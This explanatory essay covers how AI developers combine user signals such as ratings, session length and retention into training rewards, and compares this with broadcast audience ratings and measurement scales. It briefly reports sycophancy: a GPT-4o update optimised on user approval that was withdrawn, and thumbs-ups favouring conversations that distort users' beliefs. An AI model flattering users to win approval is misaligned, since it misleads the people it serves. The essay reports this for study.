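# Combining different kinds of user behaviour into one training objective for AI systems

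## Which signals do AI developers combine, and what is the combined number for?

Companies that run chatbots, coding assistants and social media feeds record what users do and use those records to change what the systems produce. A behavioural signal is a recorded user action that a developer takes as evidence about an output, such as a click, a rating, the length of a session or a visit the next day. These signals come in different units and often conflict, but a training algorithm needs a single number to maximise, and a feed needs one to rank videos. Developers therefore combine the signals into one number, called a composite, multiplying each signal by a weight that a designer picks. The composite is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developer cares about, such as whether an answer helped.

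The best-known example comes from TikTok. The New York Times columnist Ben Smith obtained an internal document headed "TikTok Algo 101". According to Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times*, the company's engineers in Beijing produced it to explain the system to nontechnical staff, and a spokeswoman confirmed that it was authentic. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, quote its formula for scoring a video:

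P(like) × w₁ + P(comment) × w₂ + E(playtime) × w₃ + P(play) × w₄

The Times did not define the terms. The natural reading, which *What Makes TikTok Tick* also adopts, is that each P is the predicted probability that the user will take an action, E is the expected playtime, and each w is the value TikTok puts on the action. TikTok then shows the user the videos with the highest scores. Gizmodo quotes the document as calling the equation "highly simplified", so the working version is presumably more complex.

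Three of the four terms are probabilities, and the fourth is a length of time. With every weight set to 1, a video with a 5 per cent chance of a like, a 1 per cent chance of a comment, a 60 per cent chance of a play and an expected playtime of 20 seconds scores 20.66. Playtime supplies 97 per cent of that score. If the same playtime is measured in minutes, the score drops to 0.99, and playtime supplies only a third of it. The weight on playtime therefore has to convert seconds to a scale comparable with the probabilities and also reflect how much TikTok values a second of viewing.

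### Signals that users give on purpose

Explicit signals include thumbs, hearts, star ratings, choices between two answers and survey replies, and most of them are rare. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers using an in-house coding assistant and found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) found heart reactions on about 0.1 per cent of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. Chai Research, which runs a platform for role-play and storytelling chatbots, found star ratings on 1 per cent of messages.

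Ratings are rare, and the people who give them are not typical. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude, and they warn that these differ from ordinary traffic. The mix of rated conversations can also shift as models make fewer basic mistakes, because users complain about those mistakes less and other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the ratings. A thumbs-up doesn't necessarily mean that the answer was good for the user. In the same study, conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got a thumbs-up more often than usual, although the ratings covered whole conversations, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. A heart may mean goodbye, since Han and colleagues found that users often leave one to end a conversation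 warmly. They also found that hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

Side-by-side choices are plentiful only where a product asks users to make them. The website Chatbot Arena shows each visitor two anonymous answers and asks for a ranking, but *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) points out that its visitors come to test models, and that their tasks are shorter and odder than everyday ones. Users can also choose an answer for its length or emoji instead of its quality, so *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of Meta's social chatbots, describes filtering training pairs by differences in both. Companies can use surveys to ask users about value directly, but they learn only about the users they ask who also answer.

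What the user types next is harder to classify. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives a simple example in which a user asks for a yes or a no, gets a sentence, and replies that they had asked for yes or no only. The user has plainly complained, but without pressing a rating button. Estimates of how often users give such feedback vary widely. Nam and colleagues' automated sentiment analysis found a positive or negative tone in about 8 per cent of turns. *WildFeedback* (2024) reports signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8 per cent of the multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of 34 second turns and in 85 of 86 turns from the fifth onwards, nearly all of it negative. They count a rephrased request as negative feedback, which probably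 explains part of the gap. Detection explains more of it, since their automatic classifier recovered only 36 per cent of the feedback in their densely labelled set.

Follow-up messages can reflect things other than the quality of the answer. Liu and colleagues noticed users praising a model for complying with requests it should have refused. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to classify real complaints, and only 47.9 per cent were classified as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a personal preference rather than correcting an error.

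### Signals that users leave behind

Implicit signals are by-products of use, so almost every user supplies them. Milli and colleagues cite Netflix, which came to rely more on viewing than on ratings because it had much more viewing data. But implicit signals are ambiguous, because people also click on things they don't value. A clickbait title, for example, raises clicks without improving the content.

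More time spent in a conversation can indicate either satisfaction or frustration. Chai Research treats longer conversations as a proxy for users' willingness to come back. At Google, Nam and colleagues found that conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. Users may well enjoy a long chat with a fictional character, whereas a long chat with a coding assistant often means they are still trying to get their code to work.

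Chai users regenerate about 20 per cent of responses, or 14 million a day, and edit another 3 per cent. Chai Research treats regeneration as a negative signal about the response. That seems right on average, though on a storytelling service some users may just want to see the scene go differently.

Accepted code is even more plentiful. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes an autocomplete tool in the Cursor code editor that handles over 400 million requests a day and logs which suggestions programmers accept. A programmer may accept a suggestion on first impression and delete it a minute later. For Composer, Cursor's coding agent, the company also tracks whether edits stay in the codebase. Nam and colleagues note that acceptance has little use in a chat assistant because there is often nothing to accept.

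Retention is the share of users who come back after a stated period. It can be measured for every user, but only once that period has passed. Chai Research counts new users who send a message on day 30, while Han and colleagues count those active between days 8 and 14. People return because the answers were good, but also out of habit or because an employer pays for the tool. Some return against their own wishes. The most severe cases of reliance that Sharma and colleagues describe include users who kept coming back compulsively after saying they meant to act independently. In the Google data, the correlation between a developer's average sentiment in one month and whether they returned the next month was only 0.15.

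### How a model learns from a reward

A language model assigns probabilities to possible responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, engineers call the model a policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. The policy writes responses, each response receives a numerical score called a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

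Sometimes the user's action supplies the reward directly. In a simplified example from Jackson and colleagues, the reward is 0.75 if the programmer accepts a code suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the tool shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion gives an average reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. A policy that maximises this reward will make a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent, a threshold set by the designers' choice of reward values.

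Chatbots rarely get such quick feedback, because users don't rate most responses. Developers fill the gap with a reward model, a second model trained to predict a rating or reaction, and use its output as the score. Nie and colleagues train two kinds. One reads the conversation and the response and estimates the probability of a signal such as a thumbs-up. The other is trained on choices between two responses. It gives each response a score r, and training fits the scores so that the probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores one point higher than B, it has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. Both kinds can score responses that no user will ever see, so a sparse signal becomes available at every training step. But the policy is then optimised for predicted reactions, including the errors in those predictions.

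Those errors are worst on text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and training a policy to raise its score tends to move it towards such text. Developers usually limit this drift with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as Han and colleagues do. This is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. In effect, the algorithm subtracts from each response's reward the quantity β × log(new probability ÷ starting probability), where β is a number the developer sets. If training has raised a response's probability from 2 per cent to 20 per cent, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23 points. A change is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than the penalty. But the penalty depends only on the size of the change, so it is the same for an improvement as for an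 equally large change for the worse.

### Ranking, training and release

TikTok's formula produces a combined score that determines which existing videos each user sees. The score doesn't change the videos themselves, at least until their makers adapt to it. Chai Research applies the same idea to chat without changing the language model. The model drafts several replies, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

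When the composite is a reward, it changes the model itself and so affects every later conversation. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the considerations behind its reward signals, and says that their relative weighting shapes the resulting behaviour. In Nie and colleagues' composite, a model of annotators' preferences is the main component, and models of user signals are secondary. Multiplying every weight by ten wouldn't change the order of TikTok's videos, but in training it has the same effect as cutting the penalty weight β to a tenth, so the model drifts further from its starting point.

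The remaining use is to choose which finished model to release. Developers usually decide with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the updated agent's edits persisted 2.28 per cent more often and that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 per cent. Often no one writes down a formula at this stage, but whoever approves a release when one measure rises and another falls has implicitly weighted them.

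A signal that the developer keeps out of the reward can still influence the model at this point. Nie and colleagues explain that they cannot train on engagement directly, because it is an aggregate statistic of user behaviour and provides no gradient. Yet they also describe their models as "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". The two statements are consistent because Meta trains a model on stand-ins for engagement, tests it on live users for seven days, and starts the next round from the traffic that the deployed model generates. Seven of the eight models it deployed after launch raised engagement over the baseline.

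Developers can raise engagement substantially just by choosing which candidate model to ship, even if engagement is never part of the training reward. Suppose a developer builds five candidates each round, which differ in engagement only by chance, and always ships the one with the highest engagement. On average, the winner will be about 1.2 standard deviations above the average candidate. If each new batch varies in the same way around the last winner, eight rounds will add more than nine standard deviations. Real tests are noisier and compare fewer candidates, so this is a rough upper estimate, but engagement would still rise.

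Retention can also influence a model earlier, when developers choose which signal to train on. Han and colleagues chose heart reactions partly because they predicted retention better than thumbs-up did. A rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of staying. They also propose checking the predicted rate of heart reactions before any release. OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o based on positive user signals, despite some expert testers' doubts, and withdrew it within days. A company can thus truthfully say that it does not train on time spent, even if it uses time spent to choose which model to release.

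### Why use behaviour at all?

The main alternative to training on user behaviour is to pay annotators to judge responses against written guidelines. Han and colleagues object that annotators' judgements may not match the goals and values of the people who use the product. Chai Research argues that annotators are costly and are poor judges of whether a conversation is engaging, which is harder to assess than accuracy. For coding agents, the alternative is simulation, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that people are hard to simulate, even though computers are fairly easy.

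Data on user behaviour are also plentiful and current. Chai Research assembled 170 million labelled examples by sampling its logs. Cursor can turn users' responses into a new version of Composer in about five hours, so the data describe the model now in use.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer encouraging but inconclusive evidence that users supply information a model lacks. They asked two models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, the larger model resolved the complaint 89 per cent of the time when the complaint was included and 70 per cent when it was not. The smaller model's rates were 53 and 26 per cent. However, the automated grader's judgements matched those of human checkers only weakly on these conversations. They matched well on answers the researchers had deliberately corrupted, where the complaint also helped both models, but a model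 had written those complaints.

Nie and colleagues had millions of real interactions but found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, so their composite relies mainly on annotators' preferences. They tried five user signals and kept two for selecting training examples: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and whether the user gave a thumbs-up.

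## How did broadcasters and advertisers turn audiences into one number?

Radio stations in the 1920s knew far less about their audiences than a chatbot company knows about its users. Listeners bought no tickets and left no record of what they heard, though some sent fan mail. Stations claimed to be the most popular, and each backed its claim with its own way of counting. Advertisers, who paid for the programmes and often produced them, wanted a single measure for choosing between stations. The industry came to call such a measure a currency, meaning that buyers and sellers agree to trade on it. To create one, somebody first had to decide which behaviour would count as listening.

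### What counted as listening or watching

According to *Rating the Audience* (Balnaves, O’Regan and Goldsmith, 2011), American radio advertisers hired the pollster Archibald Crossley in 1929 to measure the audiences of the national networks. His staff rang numbers from telephone directories and asked people what they had been listening to. They therefore counted only listeners who owned a telephone, answered it and remembered the programme.

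Crossley measured exposure, meaning who listened, for how long and how regularly, rather than how much people enjoyed what they heard, because exposure was easier to compare. Two people who enjoy a programme equally may rate it differently, one saying "like it" and the other "like it very much", but ten minutes of listening is twice as long as five for everyone. Equal listening times can still hide differences in attention, since someone may spend those ten minutes cooking and take in almost nothing.

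In the 1940s C. E. Hooper displaced Crossley by phoning people while programmes were on air. His interviewers didn't have to rely on listeners' memories, but each call recorded only one moment in one household.

Arthur Nielsen, who ran a market research company, wanted to stop relying on people's answers. In 1936 he acquired the Audimeter, a device that recorded when a radio was on and which station it was playing. He began supplying audience estimates to the radio industry in December 1942 and later metered televisions in the same way. The Audimeter couldn't detect whether anyone was in the room, so a radio playing in an empty room was still counted as having an audience.

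Paper diaries once again measured individual people, who wrote down what they heard or watched in each quarter of an hour, usually for a week. From the 1940s to the early 1960s, Australian stations could compare diaries with interviews, because two rival firms measured the same cities. Bill McNair's interviewers asked people about the day before, while George Anderson's company used diaries. McNair's firm had to question a different sample each day, so when a news bulletin's audience rose from one day to the next, nobody could tell whether more people had watched or the sample had changed. Diaries followed the same people through the week and so showed how many different people a station reached. McNair's firm adopted diaries by the mid-1960s, under pressure from the industry, and merged with Anderson's in 1973. The method depended on diligent diary keepers, though. When an Australian radio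 presenter invited them to ring in one morning in 1970, he learned that one woman had passed her diary to her nine-year-old daughter.

People meters are electronic boxes attached to television sets. Household members log in and out of them, and anyone logged in while the set is on counts as a viewer. Portable people meters pick up the sound of a broadcast, so anyone carrying one within earshot counts as part of the audience. Cable boxes and web servers can log every device instead of a sample. But Napoli (2011) points out in *Ratings and Audience Measurement* that such logs show how many televisions or computers were active and very little about who was using them.

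A new instrument can change the measured audience even if nobody's habits change. In trials, portable meters recorded less breakfast listening than diaries did. Australia's commercial radio industry, which had an interest in the higher figure, refused to believe that diary keepers had exaggerated only their breakfast listening. But breakfast radio is a routine, and someone filling in a diary from habit may well write down the usual station on a morning when they overslept.

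### Ratings, reach and gross rating points

A programme's rating is the percentage of a defined population that is watching or listening to it, and each percentage point is called a rating point. Its share is its percentage of the people who are watching or listening to anything at that time. If 400,000 people in a city of a million are watching television and 100,000 of them are watching a quiz, the quiz has a rating of 10 and a share of 25. A film shown at three in the morning to 10,000 of the 20,000 people still watching has a rating of only 1 but a share of 50.

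Advertisers seldom buy a single slot, so they add up the ratings of all the slots in a campaign. The total is the campaign's gross rating points. Five advertisements in programmes with a rating of 10 make 50 points. Reach is the percentage of the population that is exposed to the campaign at least once, and frequency is the average number of exposures among the people reached. Multiplying them gives the total:

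gross rating points = reach × frequency

Fifty points can therefore mean that half the population saw the advertisement once, or that 5 per cent saw it ten times. In the city of a million, both campaigns produce 500,000 exposures, but the first reaches 500,000 people and the second 50,000. A shop announcing a one-day sale would much prefer the first.

Real campaigns fall between these extremes because audiences partly overlap. Balnaves and colleagues cite 1975 research by Goodhardt, Ehrenberg and Collins, who found that only about 55 per cent of the people who watched one episode of a programme watched the next. Suppose an advertiser buys a slot in each of two successive episodes, both with a rating of 20, for a total of 40 rating points. About 11 per cent of the population (55 per cent of 20) will see both advertisements. The reach is 20 + 20 − 11, or 29 per cent, and the frequency is 40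 ÷ 29, or about 1.4.

The same researchers found that the overlap between two different programmes' audiences depended mainly on the ratings and hardly at all on the content. They estimated the share of the first programme's viewers who also watch the second by multiplying the second programme's rating by a constant for the channel. With a constant of 1.4 and ratings of 20 for both programmes, that share is 28 per cent, so 5.6 per cent of the population watches both. The advertiser still buys 40 points but reaches 34.4 per cent of people instead of 29.

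Comparing campaigns by gross rating points alone means choosing, even if implicitly, to give one person's tenth exposure the same weight as a new person's first. Media planners know this, so they also look at reach and frequency separately.

Advertisers also weight people. In an example from Balnaves and colleagues, a slot in a situation comedy costs $1,200 and reaches four million viewers, or 30 cents per thousand, while a slot in a football match costs $1,000 and reaches one million, or $1 per thousand. An advertiser who wants only men aged 18 to 49 gives every other viewer a weight of zero. The comedy has one million of these men and the football audience consists entirely of them, so the football slot is now cheaper, at $1 per thousand compared with $1.20 for the comedy.

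### Netflix and the meaning of a view

A streaming service records what every account plays, so it doesn't need a sample. It still has to decide what counts as a view, and Netflix has changed its rule several times. An early rule counted only people who watched at least 70 per cent of a film or episode. At the end of 2019 the company began counting any household that chose a title and watched at least two minutes of it. Netflix told shareholders, in a letter quoted in OTTVerse's *Netflix’s Top 10 List Should Be Taken With a Large Grain of Salt*, that the new figures were about 35 per cent higher on average. The same viewing of the documentary series *Our Planet* counted as 33 million households under the old rule and 45 million under the new one.

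In 2021 Netflix switched to total hours viewed and admitted that this favoured longer titles. In June 2023 it began ranking titles by "views", the hours viewed divided by the running time, according to an update to Netflix's *To All the Metrics I’ve Loved Before*. Netflix's *What We Watched the Second Half of 2025* (2026) uses the same definition, and Netflix's chart for 16 to 22 November 2026 still used views.

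By this formula, a ten-hour series watched for 100 million hours and a two-hour film watched for 20 million hours each get 10 million views, even though people spent five times as long on the series. The formula also hides how many people watched. The film's 10 million views could come from 10 million people who finished it or 20 million who stopped halfway. An executive deciding whether to pay for another season of the series would want to know whether 10 million people finished it or 100 million stopped after a one-hour first episode, but the formula gives 10 million views in both cases.

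The choice of formula affects which title ranks first. The fourth season of *Stranger Things* had led Netflix's all-time chart with 1.84 billion hours watched. The National's *Netflix has changed the way it counts viewers* (2023) divides that by a running time of 13 hours to get 140.7 million views. Ranked by views, the shorter series *Wednesday* moved ahead of it, according to Dailly's *Netflix Revamps Top 10 Viewership Statistics* (2023). The formula also affects how films rank against series. In the first half of 2026, the series *His & Hers* had 454.3 million hours and the film *War Machine* had 266.8 million, according to No Film School's *97 Billion Hours*. The series is 70 per cent ahead on hours, but the film is 41 per cent ahead on views, with 146.9 million against 104 million.

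Nielsen's American streaming charts still use watch time. Porter (2026) reports in *Streaming top 10s* that *Love Is Blind* led the original series in early November with 691 million minutes. Watch time better measures how much of people's time a title took up. Views are better for comparing titles of different lengths, which is one of the reasons Netflix gave for switching to them.

### Adding what people thought of the programmes

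The BBC sold no advertising in the 1930s, so it was free to ask what listeners thought. Balnaves and colleagues describe how Robert Silvey, who became the BBC's head of listener research in 1936, set up two separate measures. The Listening Thermometer measured how warmly people responded, using questionnaires that a panel of 350 volunteers filled in about the radio dramas they had heard. The Listening Barometer estimated the relative size of audiences from the weekly logs of thousands of volunteers. When Silvey first tried the logs on variety shows, he checked his volunteers against a control group. The volunteers listened to more variety but chose between the shows in much the same way, so he could use the logs to compare programmes.

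Silvey didn't combine the thermometer and the barometer, and management didn't want research to decide what the BBC broadcast. He compared his job to making maps, which he considered quite separate from navigating. The BBC later summarised opinion in an Appreciation Index, which averages the marks viewers give a programme to produce a score out of 100.

In the United States, the company Marketing Evaluations sells Q Scores for programmes and performers. A Q Score is the percentage of people familiar with something who call it one of their favourites. If 40 per cent of people know a programme and 12 per cent call it a favourite, its Q Score is 30. A programme that only 4 per cent of people know can have the same score, because dividing by familiarity removes the effect of audience size. A broadcaster that cares about both audience size and affection still has to decide how to combine them.

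That decision is a major reason such scores seldom became a currency. Suppose one programme has a rating of 10 and an appreciation score of 80 per cent, and a rival has a rating of 12 and a score of 65 per cent. Multiplying rating by appreciation puts the first programme ahead, by 8.0 to 7.8. If the industry gives appreciation less weight by multiplying by its square root instead, the rival leads by 9.7 to 8.9. Each network would argue for the formula that suited its own programmes, and no survey could show which formula was right. Balnaves and colleagues likewise think that competing companies could never have agreed on Silvey's measures as a universal standard.

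Advertisers also had limited use for appreciation scores, because even an accurate score could be a poor predictor of sales. In the 1960s a committee of the Advertising Research Foundation, an American industry body, set out six stages between publishing or broadcasting an advertisement and selling the product. The audience is exposed to the programme at stage two and decides whether to buy at stage six. Advertisers care most about stage six, but people who love a drama don't necessarily pay attention to the advertisements shown during it.

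The later stages are also hard to measure directly because people may refuse to take part. In the 2000s Nielsen and Arbitron, the main American radio ratings company, set up Project Apollo to record what the same people watched, heard and bought. The more the companies asked of people, the more of them refused, and the project ended. Some services have measured appreciation alongside exposure, but Napoli notes that these caught on in only a few countries.

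On an earnings call in July, Netflix (2026) said that about 20 years ago it described engagement with one number, unweighted hours, and that it has since revised its internal approach about a dozen times. Live events take about 5 per cent of its content budget and account for about 1 per cent of viewing hours. Animated series and children's programmes take the same share of the budget and account for 8 per cent of hours. Co-chief executive Greg Peters argued that Netflix's equal spending shows it values the two categories equally, which would make an hour of live programming worth about eight times as much as an hour of the other category. This is evidence of what Netflix believes, not an independent measurement of value. But six of its ten best days for new subscriptions in five years came from live events, so hours alone don't capture all of the value of live programming.

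In Stratechery's *An Interview with Netflix co-CEO Greg Peters About Engagement and Warner Bros*, Peters said that hours obviously differ in value but that the difference is "incredibly hard" to quantify. One difficulty is that an hour one person considers worthless may matter a great deal to another. Netflix won't publish its measure of quality because it considers the details a competitive advantage. Keeping the measure private is reasonable for a company managing its own business, but it means the measure can't serve as a currency, because buyers would have to take the seller's word for it.

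### How programmes changed to suit the measure

For decades, most American local television markets had full diary surveys only in certain months, known as sweeps. Stations used the results to set advertising prices until the next survey, so a large audience was worth more in those months. American networks became known for saving specials, guest stars and dramatic episodes for sweeps, though that reputation doesn't establish how much of the schedule the practice affected.

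Balnaves and colleagues document a cruder tactic, called hypoing, in which stations tried to inflate their figures, for example by running competitions during a survey. Hooper barred offenders from his radio ratings, and the threat of being barred was remarkably successful. The ban is good evidence that stations were hypoing, but it doesn't show how many listeners they gained.

There is somewhat stronger evidence that programmes changed because advertisers gave some viewers more weight than others. Balnaves and colleagues draw on *The Sponsor*, a 1978 book by the historian Erik Barnouw, who described sponsors offering networks millions of dollars to make programmes for particular groups, such as women aged 18 to 49. He also wrote that the western *Gunsmoke* was cancelled despite high ratings because its viewers were too old and too rural. The offers are better evidence than this one cancellation,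 because they bear on what networks chose to make in the first place, whereas a programme can end for several reasons at once.

The effect of ratings on radio programming can be hard to separate from other causes. Des Foster, who managed the Australian station 2GB, recalled that leading the overall ratings came to matter less if a station could lead among listeners aged 10 to 17. Stations turned to music formats aimed at particular ages. But the transistor radio had just let teenagers listen in their own rooms, away from their parents. Stations would probably have courted them even without ratings by age, though those ratings helped stations sell the teenage audience to advertisers.

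Stations also scheduled programmes for their effect on other programmes' ratings. In Australia, many television stations spent more on the main evening news than it earned, because viewers who came for the news might keep watching for the rest of the evening. A station that judged each programme only by its own rating would have cut the news budget.

### Who shapes the number

In a 1984 essay, the media scholar Eileen Meehan argued that ratings are themselves a product. She saw the company that makes them as a business responding to what its customers will pay for, rather than a disinterested scientist. On her account, commercial broadcasters care about the people included in the ratings and hardly at all about anyone else.

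The way the industry paid for ratings lends her some support. Gale Metzger, a researcher who began as Nielsen's protégé, told Balnaves and colleagues that media companies had provided at least 80 per cent of the ratings services' revenue, and about 95 per cent for network radio. Nielsen had wanted broadcasters, agencies and advertisers to pay a third each. Metzger thought that paying the largest share gave media companies the main voice and advertisers a secondary one.

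Balnaves and colleagues object that Meehan makes the process sound too smooth. They describe ratings as a convention that parties with conflicting interests had to negotiate and keep renegotiating. Researchers had to persuade reluctant stations to accept ratings, and some researchers cared more about accuracy than profit. Anderson, for example, distributed diaries from about 60 points in a regional market where McNair might have used 20, and absorbed the extra cost because the stations' livelihoods depended on the figures. This correction is fair, but it doesn't refute Meehan's main point, because buyers and sellers can bargain hard and still leave out people whom neither side wants to pay to measure.

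Ien Ang, a cultural theorist, raised a different objection in *Desperately Seeking the Audience* (1991). Broadcasters never meet their viewers, so they need a picture of "the audience" that they can plan around and sell. Ratings provide one, but only by ignoring most of what people do while watching television. In Napoli's summary, Ang objects that ratings reduce complicated behaviour to exposure and use age and sex as proxies for what people are likely to buy. A larger or fairer sample could include viewers the ratings miss, but it wouldn't meet Ang's objection because it would still measure only exposure.

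Napoli expected the measure to change. In *Audience Evolution* (2011), he argued that exposure was becoming less dominant as a measure as audiences spread across more channels, and that interactive media were making it easier to record how people responded. The industry has only partly made this change. Netflix developed a private measure of quality, but the figures it publishes in 2026 are still hours viewed, and hours viewed divided by running time.

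The industry replies to these critics that trade needs one agreed number, even a crude one. Balnaves and colleagues describe the early web, which had no such number. In 2006 one measurement service showed the messaging site eBuddy with four times the traffic of its rival Meebo, while another put Meebo ahead. Meebo's co-founder guessed that they were about the same size. An advertiser negotiating a price with either site would have had no agreed traffic figure to base it on. Metzger adds that people who buy and sell on a shared estimate check it more carefully than they would ordinary market research.

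This is a good argument for having a currency, but it applies only to trade. A broadcaster deciding which programmes to make doesn't have to agree on a number with anyone, and Silvey's BBC could look at audience size and appreciation side by side. A company training a chatbot doesn't have to agree on a number with a buyer either. It needs a single number because its training algorithm requires one, and it can choose the formula without a rival or customer objecting.

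## Can unlike signals be put on one scale?

A developer who is free to choose the formula still has to decide how to add together a thumbs-up, a minute of conversation and a return visit. This raises three problems, two of which have solutions. People often combine all three into one objection, that the signals are too different to add.

Signals that differ only in their units are the easiest to put on one scale. For example, dividing playtime in seconds by 60 gives playtime in minutes.

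Signals can also differ in how strongly they indicate the same thing. Suppose a developer wants to know whether answers helped. Users give a thumbs-up to 2 per cent of helpful answers and 0.5 per cent of unhelpful ones, and they continue the conversation after 60 per cent of helpful answers and 40 per cent of unhelpful ones. A thumbs-up then multiplies the odds that an answer helped by 4, and a continued conversation multiplies them by 1.5. If the two signals are otherwise independent, together they multiply the odds by 6, so an answer with an even chance of having helped now has an 86 per cent chance. The developer doesn't have to decide which signal matters more, because both are evidence about the same fact. In practice, though, estimating those rates requires some other way of knowing which answers helped, such as a signal the developer already trusts as a measure of value.

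The third problem arises when signals stand for different things of value. A homework chatbot can save a pupil time and also teach the pupil something. Even a developer who knew exactly how many minutes each answer saved and how much each pupil learned would still have to decide how much learning is worth an hour of free time. Philosophers call things incommensurable when they "lack a common measure" (Chang 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some writers apply the word when one option is better but nobody can say by how much, and others only when neither option is better and the two are not equally good either. Here it means that two things have no shared unit for trading off amounts of them, a problem that only the homework chatbot raises.

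### Which sums a scale allows

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee to consider whether scientists could measure human sensation. Its 19 members still disagreed when they delivered their final report in 1940. They argued partly about a scale of loudness devised by the psychologist S. S. Stevens. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how the numbers can be changed without losing the information they represent.

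On an ordinal scale, only the order matters. If star ratings are ordinal, a developer can replace the numbers 1 to 5 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 without losing any information. But the change can reverse a comparison of averages. A chatbot with two three-star ratings averages 3, while one with a one-star and a four-star rating averages 2.5. On the new numbers, the first averages 4 and the second 4.5. Stevens would still allow averages of ordinal data because they often give useful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

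On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing anywhere on the scale, but the zero is arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Weighted sums work for signals on such scales because moving a signal's zero adds the same amount to every candidate's total, which leaves their order unchanged. If a signal's unit changes, the developer can cancel out the effect by changing its weight.

A ratio scale also has a true zero. Twenty minutes is twice as long as ten, whether measured in minutes or seconds. Developers can therefore multiply such quantities as well as add them, and changing the units won't affect which product is larger.

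Statisticians have disputed Stevens's scheme since he proposed it. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use it to choose statistics ignore both the early criticisms and decades of work on data analysis. Treating the scheme as a list of forbidden calculations would be a mistake. But a developer still has a problem if two scales would serve the developer's purpose equally well and produce different winners.

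Minutes form a ratio scale only when they measure time. A developer who puts them in a composite is using them to measure something else, such as how much people got out of a conversation. A twenty-minute conversation may not be twice as valuable as a ten-minute one. If the developer knows only that longer is better, minutes are just an ordinal measure of value, and the logarithm of minutes would be equally valid.

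### A change of scale that changes the winner

Suppose a developer is choosing between two chatbots. Every conversation with model A lasts 20 minutes, and A gets 1 thumbs-up per hundred conversations. Conversations with model B last 10 minutes, and B gets 1.8 thumbs-ups per hundred. The developer gives each model one point for each minute a conversation lasts, plus ten points for each thumbs-up per hundred.

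A colleague objects that the twentieth minute of a conversation is probably worth less than the second, and suggests replacing minutes with 10 × ln(minutes), where ln is the natural logarithm. Under this formula, an extra minute still adds about one point to a ten-minute conversation, but only about half a point to a twenty-minute one.

| Model | Minutes | Thumbs-ups per hundred | Score using minutes | Score using log-minutes |
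|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.0 | 30 | 40.0 |
| B | 10 | 1.8 | 28 | 41.0 |

Given the same user behaviour, the developer would release A under the original formula and B under the colleague's. Neither formula contains an error, but they assign different values to the later minutes of a long conversation, and the session logs don't show which is right.

Ranking the models on each signal removes the units, but the winner can then depend on which other models are included. Suppose the developer uses a Borda count, giving three points to the model that comes first on a signal, two to the second and one to the third. A and B alone would tie, so the developer adds a third model, C. If C's conversations last 15 minutes and get 0.5 thumbs-ups per hundred, A beats B by 5 points to 4. If they last 8 minutes and get 1.4, B beats A by 5 to 4. C comes last in both cases, yet its figures determine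 which of the other two wins. A team that wanted B to win could enter several more models like the second version of C, each of which would add a point to B's lead on thumbs-ups.

### What a weight asserts

The original formula has a weight of 10 on thumbs-ups and 1 on minutes, so one more thumbs-up per hundred conversations makes up for ten fewer minutes in every conversation. That is 1,000 minutes over a hundred conversations, which means the formula counts a single thumbs-up as much as almost 17 hours of conversation. The weights therefore don't show that the developer considers thumbs-ups ten times as important. In general, if a score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, one extra unit of x₁ makes up for the loss of w₁ ÷ w₂ units of x₂.

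If the developer measures time in seconds instead of minutes, the weight on time falls to 1/60 of its previous value, but a thumbs-up is still worth the same amount of time. The size of a weight therefore can't express how important a signal is. A team might agree that satisfaction matters more than engagement and still not know how many minutes of use to give up for one thumbs-up. A large weight also doesn't guarantee that a signal has much effect on the ranking, because the effect also depends on how much the signal varies from one candidate to the next.

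With log-minutes, the exchange rate between thumbs-up and minutes depends on how long conversations last. For small losses of time, one more thumbs-up per hundred offsets lost minutes at a rate of ten when conversations last ten minutes, and twenty when they last twenty.

Exchange rates make the choice between A and B easier to discuss. B's conversations are ten minutes shorter than A's and get 0.8 more thumbs-ups per hundred. B should win under the original formula only if one more thumbs-up per hundred is worth more than 12.5 minutes per conversation (10 ÷ 0.8). People who would struggle to name an exact rate may still be confident that it is above or below 12.5 minutes.

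### When neither option is better

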